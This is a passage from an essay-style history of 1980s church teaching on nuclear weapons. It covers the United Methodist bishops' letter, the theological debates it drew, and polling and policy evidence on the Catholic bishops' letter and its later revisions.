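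The bishops might have replied that a government could keep its warheads only to trade them for the other side's, with no intention of ever firing one. Such a government would still deter attack as long as its enemies were unsure of its intentions, but it would not be threatening anyone. It would no longer intend to do wrong, though it would have to hide the fact that it would never retaliate. In practice, the two groups of bishops were closer than their language suggests. Both would have let the superpowers keep nuclear weapons while negotiating them away. The Catholics would have called that deterrence and put conditions on it, while the Methodists refused to call it deterrence.

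The Methodists' policy proposals were also close to the Catholics'. The bishops called for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests and a mutual, verifiable freeze on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. They asked for agreements never to use such weapons first, although they taught that using them in retaliation was also wrong. That request makes sense as a step governments might accept before the rest. In the Wichita draft, the bishops also called for rapid, phased cuts and the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from forward areas. They condemned the main weapons on both sides that could destroy the other's forces, naming the American MX, Trident and Pershing II and the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles and Typhoon submarines.

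The most distinctive item was a ban on all weapons in space, defensive as well as offensive. President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down missiles in flight, to end dependence on the threat of retaliation. Anyone who thinks deterrence holds creation hostage has some reason to want such a shield, but the bishops had no confidence that it would work and objected to its cost. The foundation document called it a "dangerous and foolish technical fix" for essentially political problems. Building a shield could also make the other side more likely to fire early, because a shield that stops most missiles but not all is most useful against an enemy whose forces a first strike has already weakened.

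### Just peace

The bishops thought that neither pacifism nor the just-war tradition was adequate to the nuclear crisis. They still valued both but proposed to go beyond them to a "just peace", based on the biblical idea of *shalom*, a Hebrew word for peace in the sense of wholeness and well-being. In the foundation document, shalom includes harmony between humanity and the rest of creation as well as among people, so damage to the living world is itself a breach of peace. The Catholic bishops had come close to this idea in their survey of the Old Testament but did not develop it.

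The idea of a just peace also explains why so much of the foundation document is about money and poverty. Two of the six chapters listed in the catalogue record for *In defense of creation* (1986) deal with the arms race's effects on American society and the world community. If peace includes justice, a country that avoids war by taking food from the poor to pay for missiles does not have peace. Governments also could not achieve a just peace alone, and the bishops asked churches at every level to support full-time ministries of peace education and action.

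The bishops' objection to the older traditions is less clear. The Los Angeles Times reported that, in the Wichita draft, they considered just-war theories obsolete because of nuclear weapons. They wrote that a nuclear war was "bound" to violate discrimination horribly, and that they could not imagine anyone honouring proportionality in one. But discrimination and proportionality are just-war tests, and they do not become obsolete because a nuclear war would plainly fail them.

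The bishops may have meant that the just-war tests were designed for judging wars and are of little use in judging forty years of armed peace. Pacifism, which concerns what Christians should refuse to do, offers no guidance on how two governments could dismantle their warheads in step. The bishops also had a practical reason to look for common ground, because the United Methodist Church includes both pacifists and believers in just war, and they needed both groups. Stanley Hauerwas, a Methodist theologian and pacifist quoted in EPPC's *The Hauerwas Theses* (1987), complained that they never made clear why the two traditions fell short. He later contributed an epilogue to *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*, a book-length critique of the letter by the just-war theorist Paul Ramsey.

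United Methodists for Religious Liberty and Human Rights, a conservative group based in Washington, accused the bishops of failing to deal with "the threat of Marxist-Leninist totalitarianism". This objection was stronger than conservatives may have realized, because the bishops had made justice part of peace. By that definition, people living under a police state did not have peace, so the bishops could not set aside the character of the Soviet government, as they could have if they had defined peace as merely the absence of war. They did mention repression in general terms, but by their own theory they should have said more.

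### The three statements compared

The Methodist bishops gave creation a larger role than the Catholic bishops did and claimed less binding authority. The table compares their texts with the Catholic letter and the statement of the World Council's Vancouver assembly.

| | Catholic bishops, 1983 | World Council of Churches, 1983 | United Methodist bishops, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What nuclear war wrongs** | Innocent people first, then civilization and the created order, and God as their maker | Humanity; the clause gives no specific theological grounds | Creation as a whole, with human beings as part of it, and God as its owner |
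| **Use** | Never against cities and never first; deep scepticism about any limited reply | A crime against humanity | An unconditioned no to any use |
| **Possession** | Acceptable for deterrence, within limits | Production and deployment are crimes; a treaty should outlaw possession | Acceptable for a strictly limited time while nuclear states disarm together |
| **Deterrence** | Conditional acceptance as a step toward disarmament | No room for it, since it requires deployment | No blessing, even for an interim; an idol of national security |
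| **Authority claimed** | Binding principles, with applications that Catholics must weigh seriously but may reject | None over member churches beyond the statement's own truth and wisdom | Pastoral and prophetic guidance, with no claim to a church consensus |

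## The dispute over whether humans can destroy God's creation

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the secular journalist Jonathan Schell argued that human extinction would be a different kind of evil from the deaths of even billions of people. Theologians who agreed on little else took up the book. Stanley Hauerwas accused the Methodist bishops of reasoning like Schell, while Gordon Kaufman of Harvard drew on the book to argue that Christians had to rethink their idea of God. The bishops had assumed without much argument that humans have the power to destroy what God made, and Hauerwas and Kaufman disagreed about whether they do.

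### Extinction as a second death

Schell compared two imaginary catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million on a habitable earth, and their descendants may one day restore the old numbers. In the other, a substance sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so humanity dies out without anyone's life being cut short. A nuclear war that caused extinction would both kill the living and prevent all future generations from being born. Schell feared that horror at the deaths would hide the loss of future generations, which he called the "second death".

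He admitted that it is hard to name the victims of extinction, since people who never exist cannot suffer. His answer relied on Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world, the institutions, arts and knowledge that each generation receives and hands on. The common world survives a person's death, but extinction ends it, along with the setting in which anyone's work has meaning beyond their own lifetime.

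Schell thought that a nuclear war might cause human extinction, and he argued that this possibility was enough to make the gamble wrong. The stake is infinite, he wrote, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people have no right to take the risk and must act as if they knew that a war would end the species. This arithmetic is the weakest part of the book. If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives infinity again, so a one-in-ten risk counts as no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk. Anyone trying to protect humanity needs to tell those risks apart, especially if disarmament carries some small risk of its own. Schell could have argued that extinction is so much worse than other disasters that even a modest reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

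Schell also thought the danger was permanent. A world council could order the destruction of every warhead, the factories that make them, and the factories that equip those factories, but this would gain a few decades at most, because people would still know the physics. He concluded that only a lasting political arrangement could keep humanity safe.

Schell's account of value fits badly with creation theology. He held that other things in creation have their worth for human beings, and that beauty "goes to waste" without anyone to see it. In Genesis, God calls the seas and the animals good before he creates people. Schell did call the nuclear danger an ecological one, and DIIS's *Today’s debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration* credits him with linking nuclear war to the extinction of other species. But he described such a war, viewed from outside human life, as an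 evolutionary setback perhaps no greater than the loss of the dinosaurs. The physical world would certainly go on. His book therefore argues powerfully that nuclear war endangers humanity's future, but it gives little support to the charge that such a war offends the Creator.

The philosopher Karl Jaspers had written in 1958 that it might be right to stake all human life for the sake of freedom. Schell replied that people may sacrifice their own lives, but a government that stakes everyone's life is sacrificing other people, including the unborn, who have no say. By the same principle, he did not think that survival justifies everything. He argued that if survival becomes the supreme end, governments can excuse any crime short of extinction as a means to it, and he thought that both Socrates and Christ had taught people not to answer evil with evil.

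### Hauerwas against the Methodist bishops

A pacifist might have been expected to welcome a letter that condemned all use of nuclear weapons. Hauerwas (1986), in *A Pacifist Response to In Defense of Creation*, did not. The Catholic writer George Weigel quoted his objections at length in March 1987 for EPPC, the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington. The most famous concerns human power, and it runs roughly as follows:

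1. The bishops accept that nuclear weapons have given humanity the power to destroy God's creation.
2. Anyone who accepts this also accepts that human beings have taken control of their own existence.
3. But human existence is in God's hands. People cannot settle its meaning by ending it, any more than a suicide settles the meaning of a life.
4. The bishops' claim is therefore "promethean and theologically scandalous". (In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods.)

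The second step is doubtful, because people might be able to wreck the living world without being its masters, just as a child can smash a watch without being able to make or mend one. Whether the first step describes the bishops fairly depends on what they meant by destroying creation.

Hauerwas's objection about survival goes deeper:

1. The bishops seem to assume that if the whole species dies, all human life loses its meaning.
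2. Christians believe that God has given people a destiny that neither their own deaths nor the death of the species can cancel.
3. To make the meaning of life depend on the survival of the species is therefore "a form of atheism".

Hauerwas hoped the bishops had taken this position without realizing it. He thought it was a strange message from people who worship a God "willing to die on a cross".

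If the bishops did make survival the highest good, Hauerwas was right to object. But the argument does not show that extinction would be a small evil, or that causing it would be a small sin. Christians believe that a murder victim's destiny is safe with God, but they do not think any better of the murderer for that, and they can judge someone who kills the whole species in the same way.

Hauerwas's third objection was to the bishops' statement that the command to love enemies is "more than a benevolent ideal" because human well-being and even survival depend on it. He answered that loving enemies might just as easily shorten Christians' lives, and that the command would still bind them. Survival therefore cannot be the reason for obeying it. He added that pacifists and just-war theorists both hold that Christians must be ready to die rather than treat a neighbour unjustly. The conclusion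 is sound, but it is not clear that the bishops denied it, since they could think that survival depends on loving enemies without thinking that survival is the reason to love them.

William Willimon, the minister at Duke University's chapel, made the complaint about survival more personal in *The Things That Make for Peace* (1987). He asked why there had been no peace movement in 1946 and answered, "Because it was our bomb." He thought the bishops had taken up the cause of peace only when the weapons could reach them. In his view, those who trusted in the bomb and those who trusted in its abolition both wanted to save themselves whatever the consequences, which might include leaving Eastern Europe enslaved. Christians could work for peace without terror, he argued, because they believed that God had already decided the outcome of history in the death of Jesus.

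Willimon's account of the history is unfair, because in 1946 a commission of the Federal Council of Churches condemned the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as morally indefensible. But he had a point about motives, because a church that finds a weapon sinful only once an enemy also has it should examine its reasons.

### Ramsey and the choice between traditions

Paul Ramsey of Princeton, a Methodist layman like Hauerwas, attacked the letter from a just-war position. According to the magazine Providence, his books of the 1960s began the modern revival of just-war thinking, and the Catholic drafting committee invited him to present his views. In *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*, according to his publisher's summary, Ramsey (1988) argued that the letter's theological flaws led to gaps in its moral argument and to "strangely utopian politics".

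Much of the dispute concerns eschatology, or how history ends. Ramsey drew extensively on the Mennonite John Howard Yoder, who had given the standard for judging such politics. Yoder (1954), in *Peace Without Eschatology?*, argued that Christians live in two overlapping ages. In the old one, states use force to keep a rough order among selfish people. The new one began with Christ, and the church is supposed to live by it already, but only God can complete it. When pacifists speak of peace, they mean the goal God will bring about, and they do not promise that their own conduct will produce it. Refusing to fight is right, Yoder wrote, "not because it works" but because it anticipates God's final victory. He thought Christians who expected politics to deliver that victory had confused the two ages.

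By this standard, the Methodists' "just peace" looks open to criticism, because their bishops based it on the biblical promise of a healed creation and then offered it to governments as a policy. The Catholic bishops were more careful to distinguish that promise from present conditions. *Waiting for Armageddon* (2020) explains that pacifists such as the monk Thomas Merton held that God's Kingdom had already come and that Christians must live by its demands. The Catholic bishops believed that the Kingdom had begun but was unfinished, which allowed governments to use force in the meantime.

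The same teaching limits how much weight a church can put on the survival of creation. Writing about genetics in 1970, Ramsey observed that Jews and Christians have always believed that God means to kill us all in the end, and will succeed. On that view, Christians must not wrong their neighbours while the human race lasts, but they have no duty to do whatever it takes to keep it going. A doctrine of creation that treats the end of the world as the worst thing that could happen leaves out the Christian belief that the world will end.

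As his title states, Ramsey mainly wanted the bishops to choose between just war and pacifism. In *Christian Pacifism and Just-War Tenets*, Miller (1986) described the ethicist James Childress's view that both traditions begin with a duty not to kill or injure. Pacifists treat this duty as absolute, while just-war theorists think a stronger duty can sometimes override it. If Childress was right, bishops could reasonably speak for both groups whenever no stronger duty applied, as they believed was the case in a nuclear war.

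Ramsey started from love of neighbour instead. He liked to ask what the Good Samaritan should have done if he had arrived while the robbers were still beating their victim. Ramsey thought love might then require force to protect the victim. He thought love also limits that force, because the robbers are neighbours too, and forbids any direct attack on people doing no harm. So he believed a just war can be an act of love, which pacifists deny. A church cannot hold both positions, nor can it go beyond them by combining parts of each.

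Ramsey compared the Methodist letter with *The Challenge of Peace* at length. The comparison favours the Catholics on choosing between traditions. They gave each tradition its own place, saying that governments have a duty to defend their people against aggression and that individuals may refuse to fight, so a reader can tell which rules apply to whom. The Methodist bishops condemned deterrence and then allowed governments to keep their warheads for a time, and it is hard to say which tradition supports that combination.

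Hauerwas had made the same complaint from the other side. He compared the letter to a lawyer's brief, in which any argument that helps the client is acceptable, even if it contradicts the others. He saw this as letting the end justify the means, which both traditions reject.

J. Philip Wogaman, also a Methodist ethicist, was more forgiving of the church's mixed position. He reviewed Ramsey's book for *The Journal of Religion* (Wogaman 1989), and two decades later he defended what he called Methodism's "responsible ambivalence". Both traditions regard war as an evil and put the burden of proof on those who want to fight, and together they rule out a good deal. Wogaman remembered a theologian who wanted to use "just one nuke" on North Vietnam, which neither tradition, as he understood them, could have approved.

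This is a fair defence of a church that contains both kinds of Christian, but a weaker defence of the letter. A Methodist officer deciding whether to serve on a missile submarine needs to know whether threatening retaliation can ever be right, and the two traditions may disagree about that.

### Kaufman and McFague on God and the world

Kaufman thought the bomb had discredited the doctrine to which Hauerwas appealed. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), based on lectures he gave in Manchester, he started from the possibility that people could end human history. Two common Christian responses were to expect nuclear war as part of God's plan and to be sure that God would never let humanity die out. Kaufman thought both weakened people's sense of responsibility. He denied that providence guarantees human survival, and he asked Christians to give up both the idea of a sovereign God who controls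 history and the hope of a life after death.

Kaufman kept the word "God" but proposed using it for the whole complex of physical, biological and cultural processes that have produced human life and still sustain it. On this account a nuclear war would be a disaster for God as well as for people, and he wrote that "our fate on earth has become God's."

Kaufman, who had gone further than other theologians in 1985, later changed his mind about part of this. According to *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (James, 2025), he came to identify God with the creativity at work throughout the universe. On this view, nuclear war could end humanity's share in that creativity, but the creativity would continue and produce non-human kinds of value.

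James also asks whether Kaufman was wrong to treat God's power and human responsibility as rivals, so that more of one means less of the other. Most of the Christian tradition has denied that they compete. *Not a Sparrow Falls*, a 1989 paper in the proceedings of the Catholic Theological Society of America, surveys the alternatives. Thomas Aquinas taught that a single act can come from both God and a human being, because they are causes on different levels. John Calvin believed that God controls every drop of rain, yet he held people responsible for what they do. The twentieth-century Jesuit Karl Rahner held that dependence on God and genuine freedom increase together.

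None of these views guarantees that humanity will survive on earth. Augustine, who had a very strong doctrine of providence, thought that God worked out his purposes through a history full of destruction. Kaufman was therefore right to reject the guarantee, but he did not need to reject divine sovereignty too. A Christian can believe both that God governs the world and that God might let people ruin a large part of it.

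Sallie McFague of Vanderbilt University also wanted to replace the image of God as a king. In a review of her 1987 book *Models of God. Theology for an Ecological, Nuclear Age*, Alsford lists the alternatives she explored: the world as God's body, and God as mother, lover and friend. Alsford notes that the book is about how to do theology, not about nuclear policy as such. McFague conceded that the image of the body might shock people, but in *The World as God’s Body*, on Religion Online, she traced it to the Stoics and noted that it had tempted early Christian writers such as Tertullian and Irenaeus.

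If the world is God's body, nuclear war would injure God, whereas on the stewardship reading it would damage something that belongs to God. The image directly explains why a war that destroyed only fish and forests would still be an offence against the Creator. But it also implies that creatures can hurt God, which many Christians would find harder to accept than anything in the Methodist letter. The scale of the injury is uncertain too, because McFague (1990), in *Imaging a Theology of Nature*, described God as embodied by the universe, and the earth is a very small part of the universe.

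### Nuclear war as fulfilled prophecy

Many American Protestants understood the bomb through biblical prophecy. Popular books on the subject, above all Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), taught readers to look for Armageddon in current events, and some readers believed the Bible had foretold nuclear war. If they were right, such a war would carry out God's plan for creation and could hardly be an attack on it.

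Schell called equating nuclear war with the Day of Judgment a perversion of religion. On the Day of Judgment, he pointed out, God raises the dead and gives everyone perfect justice, and a nuclear war would do neither. People who equate the two claim to know God's will, and they excuse themselves from responsibility for something human beings would be doing.

Hauerwas believed that God's purposes would outlast human extinction. He did not hold the prophetic view that extinction would accomplish them. Still, anyone confident about how history ends needs to add that God's power to bring good out of an evil act does not make the act permissible.

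### Three claims about human power

People who say that nuclear weapons threaten God's creation may be making any of three claims:

- Humans can end all that God made.
- Humans can ruin the part of creation that God entrusted to them.
- Humans wrong God by preparing to ruin it, whatever God then permits.

Hauerwas's objection defeats the claim that humans can end creation. That claim is factually false, since all the warheads in the world could not affect the stars and would probably not end life on earth. It is also impossible on the usual Christian view, in which everything exists only because God keeps it in existence, and no creature could change that. The Catholic bishops' sentence about the power "to virtually destroy God's creation" therefore fails if readers take it literally. *Nuclear Weapons and the Quest for Disarmament*, a statement from a panel of the Catholic Theological Society,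 fails on the same reading when it calls the weapons the most severe threat to "the Reign of God" in millions of years. If God reigns, a missile cannot threaten that reign, although it can certainly threaten people trying to live by it.

The objection does not apply to the claim that humans can ruin creation. Christians have always believed that people can kill one another, burn forests and lay cities waste, and nobody calls that belief promethean. Nuclear weapons increase the scale of the damage. God did not prevent Hiroshima or the Holocaust, so the claim that God would step in before the damage became too great needs a specific promise to support it. The obvious candidate is the covenant in Genesis 9, but there God promises never again to destroy the earth by a flood, which does not limit what people can do to it.

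The Bible also gives some support to the idea that human wrongdoing endangers creation. *Not a Sparrow Falls* reports the biblical scholar Jon Levenson's reading of the story of Noah, in which human injustice threatens to undo God's work and return the world to the waters from which it came. Levenson also found that some psalms treat God's mastery over chaos as a victory that God had to win and has yet to complete. This makes it harder to dismiss the bishops' language as modern arrogance. But in Genesis God sends the flood, so people provoke the disaster without having the power to cause it themselves.

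Most of what the bishops wrote requires only the claim about ruin. In the passages Willimon quotes, the Methodists said that a nuclear war would leave all biological life on earth "gravely threatened", which is much weaker than saying it would end. The Catholic summary's phrase about threatening the created order is similar. In the lecture *The Nuclear Dilemma*, Theodore Hesburgh (1988) kept the Catholic letter's words about the first generation "since Genesis" but changed the ending to say that people could now destroy the human species and make the planet uninhabitable. This is still a strong claim about the effects of a war, and scientists may dispute it, but it does not imply that humans are equal to God.

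The Methodists needed the claim about preparation for their verdict on deterrence. Bishop Grove's comparison with hostage-taking depends on it, and the foundation document nearly states it outright. The bishops wrote that their No to nuclear weapons was a refusal to take part in a "nuclear idolatry that presumes to usurp the sovereignty of the God of shalom". The word "presumes" implies that people cannot take God's place and that the sin is to act as if they could.

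Here the bishops condemned the presumption that Hauerwas accused them of endorsing. He could fairly complain that the letter was inconsistent, since its grander sentences about human power suggest that humans have succeeded in usurping God's authority. But belief in God's sovereignty does not weaken the claim about preparation, because the charge of usurpation assumes that God has that authority.

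A defender of deterrence can still deny that a threat made to prevent war is an offence against creation. A doctrine of providence won't settle that argument, which is about intentions and how well deterrence works.

### Bishops as advisers on policy

The other main objection was that the bishops had become one more political faction. Hauerwas complained that the Methodist letter gave far more space to strategy than to theology, and that the bishops seemed happier condemning missile defence than proclaiming God's sovereignty. He feared outsiders would conclude that Christian beliefs were only decoration for opinions reached on other grounds. Weigel agreed in EPPC. He thought the bishops should have worked on moral education, and that by taking sides in party politics they were "running for lower office".

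Weigel hoped that a letter with better moral arguments would improve American strategy. Hauerwas was less interested in strategy and wanted a better letter to help the church be a community that believes "truth more important than survival".

Ramsey had made a related argument about church councils in *Who Speaks for the Church?*, a response to a 1966 World Council conference in Geneva. Christianity Today's *An Ecumenical Bombshell* welcomed the book and its insistence that the church has no revelation or special competence to settle detailed policy questions. Ramsey accepted a similar limit for himself. According to Providence, he mostly left the decision to go to war to political leaders because he thought a moralist had neither the expertise nor the standing to make it.

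Yet Ramsey wrote in detail about nuclear weapons and the war in Vietnam. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a scholar's factual errors reflect only on the scholar, while a church council speaks in the name of members who may know more about the subject than it does.

The Catholic bishops replied that principles are of little use if nobody applies them, and they had distinguished binding principles from their applications. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, later made much the same distinction between the church's authority on faith and personal morality and its advice on public policy. The Methodist bishops pointed to their readers' freedom to disagree.

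The reply is convincing when the principle applies almost directly to the case. Anyone who accepts that non-combatants must not be attacked can see that a plan to burn a city is wrong, and Ramsey saw it as clearly as the bishops did. The reply is less convincing for a ban on missile defence, because judging whether a shield would make war more likely means forecasting technology and the behaviour of governments, and bishops have no special insight into either.

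A church that condemns preparing for nuclear war has to address some policy questions, because it has to say what counts as preparing. It can describe the kind of weapon it objects to, such as one useful mainly for striking first, and leave officers and engineers to decide which missiles fit the description. The Catholic bishops came close to this, but the Methodists' draft listed missiles and submarines by name.

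## The effect of the statements and later church teaching on nuclear weapons

The best measurements of the statements' effect concern American Catholics in the years around the bishops' letter *The Challenge of Peace*. The effect on governments is harder to trace. Within the Catholic Church, the letter mattered for decades because the bishops had accepted nuclear deterrence on conditions, and someone had to keep checking whether governments met them.

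### Catholic opinion before and after the letter

The General Social Survey interviews a new national sample of about 1,500 American adults in the spring of most years. One question is whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". Andrew Greeley, a Catholic priest and sociologist, compared the answers from 1983, collected shortly before the bishops voted, with those from 1984. In April 1985 he reported in the National Catholic Reporter that opposition to this spending had risen by about 20 percentage points among Catholics, a very large change for one year.

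The political scientist Kenneth Wald went over the same data in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992). He agreed that Catholics had reacted sharply against military spending, but found that the reaction was short-lived. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were only five points more likely than Protestants to think the country spent too much on the military. The gap had been about that size before the letter, so the effect had probably disappeared within two years.

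Wald also found that Catholics with strong ties to their church were the most receptive to the message. In earlier decades, devout Catholics had tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. This reversal is better evidence of the letter's influence than the size of the change, because there is no obvious reason why a general shift in the national mood would affect committed Catholics most.

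Henry Kenski and William Lockwood disputed the finding in 1988. In a 1984 experiment, the survey's designers had put the old question to only about a third of the sample, asking another third about "national defense" and the rest about "strengthening national defense". Kenski and Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the old question. They concluded that the two groups did not really differ over defence spending and that the wording had produced the gap. Wald replied that the old question was better because it was more precise.

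Both sides could be partly right. Of the three questions, only the old one mentions armaments, and Catholics who had heard about the bishops' letter may have turned against armaments without turning against defence. In that case, the letter had a real but narrow effect. But if Catholics made up a quarter of the 1984 sample, a third of that sample would have included only about 120 of them. With so few people, chance alone could move the result by eight or nine points either way, which is too little to explain a rise of 20 points but enough to leave the true size of the rise in doubt.

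The design has other limits. Because the survey samples different people each year, it cannot show that any individual changed their mind. People in the "before" sample could already have heard about the bishops' drafts, which had been in the news since 1982. The question also does not mention nuclear weapons. The bishops were prepared to accept some spending on conventional forces if it reduced reliance on nuclear weapons, so a Catholic who fully agreed with them might have found the question hard to answer.

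Few Catholics seem to have known the letter by name. Four years after it came out, fewer than a third volunteered that they had heard of it. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 per cent of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a national survey in 1989, 28 per cent of Catholics had heard their local pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 per cent had heard about abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference acted mainly as a clearing house for information and gave parishes no programme for discussing the letter.

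Wald pointed out that people can absorb an idea without knowing where it came from. He also cited two studies in which knowing that the message came from the bishops did not affect whether people accepted it. The bishops carefully distinguished grades of authority, but their authority may have persuaded hardly anyone, and people may have been persuaded by the arguments or the publicity instead.

Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about the letter, thought that most Catholics had agreed with the bishops before it was published. In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), he said that they had been "doves for a generation". Gallup polls from 1982 to 1984 found that between 70 and 84 per cent of Catholics supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Castelli thought the letter had raised support further, because a University of Notre Dame study found 92 per cent in favour. But the Notre Dame study surveyed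 parishioners, while Gallup surveyed anyone who identified as Catholic, so the difference is weak evidence that the letter raised support.

The magazine's own poll covered only its readers, who were probably more opposed to nuclear weapons than other Catholics. Three quarters of them thought no war involving nuclear weapons could be just, and only 16 per cent believed God would intervene to stop one. On divine intervention, they were closer to Gordon Kaufman than most theologians were.

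Nobody seems to have measured the Methodist letter's effect in a comparable way. The bishops called for full-time peace ministries, but 25 years later many Methodists knew of little follow-up.

### The White House, the freeze and the treaties

The Reagan administration took the Catholic bishops seriously enough to try to change what they wrote. According to Time, officials feared that criticism of deterrence would encourage the peace movement and build pressure for one-sided disarmament, weakening the American position in arms talks. William Clark therefore published an open letter to Cardinal Bernardin during the debate on the second draft. The day after the final vote, the New York Times reported that the bishops' work had caused the White House "great concern" and that there had been efforts to modify the drafts, as quoted in the Jesuit magazine America.

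The third draft was more to the government's liking, but in Chicago the bishops undid some of the changes. Clark's assurance about civilians survived, and it kept the American deterrent from failing the test of discrimination outright.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze was already strong when the bishops voted. A freeze resolution before Congress, included in a Reagan Library file (2021), called on the two superpowers to decide when and how to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and then to make major cuts. James Hickey, the Catholic archbishop of Washington, pledged his support. In November 1982 voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The New Jersey ballot, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, proposed spending the savings on human needs and tax reduction.

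The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, one day after the vote in Chicago. It had been debating the resolution for weeks, so the letter can hardly have been the cause. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

People have made opposite claims about the letter's part in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Castelli thought the bishops might have helped bring political leaders back to negotiations. Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, told his fellow bishops in 1988 that the treaty would never have existed if the government had followed their advice. *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense* (Bullert, 1989), a hostile account for the Heritage Foundation, reports the remark. Ryan presumably reasoned that a freeze would have kept American missiles out of Europe while leaving the Soviet ones there, so the United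 States would have had nothing to trade. This is a fair point about a freeze on its own, but the bishops had also asked for deep cuts.

Most explanations of the treaty begin with the two leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted relief from the cost of the arms race, and in early 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States first accept limits on missile defence. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years. The 1991 treaty, which cut long-range weapons, followed from the same change in Soviet policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protest more credit, arguing in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons pushed both governments toward disarmament. Churches were a large part of that movement in the United States and Western Europe, but nobody has found a way to measure their share of its influence.

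Claims about the influence of churches need checking. In a footnote, Wald repeats a suggestion that the timing of the Catholic letter was instrumental in getting the Senate to ratify the SALT II treaty, but the Senate never ratified it.

Bishops have also lobbied for particular treaties. The American bishops' conference, now called the USCCB, keeps a list of its statements on nuclear weapons. In October 1999 a bishop endorsed a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the Senate rejected it within a week. In 2010 the conference wrote to the Senate three times in support of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and the Senate approved it that December. The bishops probably did not decide either vote.

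### The review of 1986 to 1988

The bishops had set no deadline for progress toward disarmament and had not said who would judge it, but in practice they judged it themselves. A committee under Bernardin took testimony on the morality of deterrence in 1986 and 1987, and about 250 bishops adopted its report at Collegeville, Minnesota, in June 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the bishops reaffirmed their conditional acceptance of deterrence.

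Many people had expected the bishops to condemn deterrence. Bullert thought the 1987 treaty and the new openness in the Soviet Union had stopped them, which is plausible because the superpowers had just begun to do what the bishops' third condition required. Pax Christi USA, a Catholic peace group whose members included more than sixty bishops, objected that the report should have condemned deterrence outright.

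The hardest new question was missile defence. The bishops had not discussed the Strategic Defense Initiative in their letter because Reagan had announced it on 23 March 1983, only weeks before they finished. Its supporters now said it was morally better than deterrence because it would protect people instead of threatening to kill them. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988) gives the committee's answer. The bishops wrote that their own letter had helped to spread dissatisfaction with deterrence. That dissatisfaction had helped to create demand for the programme, which they went on to criticize.

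They agreed that the aim was good. But everyone shared it, they argued, so the real dispute was about "means and consequences", and they considered three of these:

- **Whether it would work.** The administration's own arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, had said that a shield must be feasible, must survive attack, and must cost less to extend than the other side would spend on overcoming it. A study group of the American Physical Society estimated that it would take ten years or more of research just to judge one of the main technologies.
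- **Whether it would make war more likely.** The bishops feared that a partial shield could tempt either side to fire first. They cited a principle from a Vatican statement of 1976, that a move beyond deterrence must not leave the world in more danger than before.
- **What it would cost.** Congress had more than doubled the programme's budget in two years, to $3.2 billion. The bishops held that a programme without a clear technical and strategic consensus behind it should not take money while other human needs went unmet.

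They concluded that the government should continue the research within the limits of the 1972 treaty on missile defence but should not proceed with deployment.

Bullert accused them of reversing their own ethics. In 1983, he said, they had held that good consequences could not excuse a wrong intention, but now they objected to risky consequences even when the intention was good. The two positions are consistent in the just-war tradition, which requires an act to pass the tests of both discrimination and proportionality.

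Bullert's complaint about the consensus rule is stronger. If a programme needs a clear consensus of experts to get funding, its opponents can stop it just by continuing to disagree. The committee's fairness was also disputed. The general in charge of the programme complained that the committee had not sought technical information from his office, and Bernardin replied that administration officials had briefed it for "most of one day".

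The draft had called deployment "morally deficient". According to Crisis Magazine's *Good News from Collegeville*, Cardinal John O'Connor of New York found the term confusing and offered milder wording. Bernardin accepted it, and the bishops adopted the report unanimously. They were more united than in 1983, though the report's cautious conclusion on deterrence must have helped.

### How conditional acceptance ended

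By the tenth anniversary of the letter, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops marked the anniversary in November 1993 with a statement on peacemaking, *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace*. The bishops acknowledged that some Catholics now wanted the acceptance of deterrence withdrawn. These Catholics asked, among other things, how a country that called its own nuclear weapons morally necessary could tell others to do without them. The bishops kept their 1983 judgment, which they said "remains a useful guide".

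In 1993, however, the bishops made their conditions for accepting nuclear deterrence stricter. They said the United States should reject any proposal to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear threats. Nuclear powers could justify their deterrents only temporarily, and only if they took the lead in building a more just international order. Most importantly, the bishops wrote that eliminating nuclear weapons was more than a moral ideal and "should be a policy goal". A government that halved its arsenal and meant to keep the rest could have claimed in 1983 that it was making progress toward disarmament, but it would not meet the conditions as worded in 1993.

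The bishops also wrote that they "abhor any use of nuclear weapons". The Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition* takes this as a rejection of all use. If that reading is right, the statement brings back the problem of deterrence by bluff, which the bishops had avoided in 1983 by leaving a little room for justified retaliation.

Seventy-five bishops in Pax Christi decided in June 1998 that the time was up. In Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), they went through three conditions and found that the United States met none of them:

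- Deterrence was supposed to be an interim policy. But the government planned to spend $60 billion over about a dozen years on maintaining and modernizing its nuclear weapons complex, and the Department of Energy's timetable ran to 2065.
- The only purpose of the weapons was supposed to be preventing others from using theirs. But a presidential directive of 1997 had extended their role to deterring chemical and biological attacks and protecting other vital interests.
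- Deterrence was supposed to be a step toward disarmament. The United States and Russia had scrapped many weapons, but the United States had no intention of giving up the rest.

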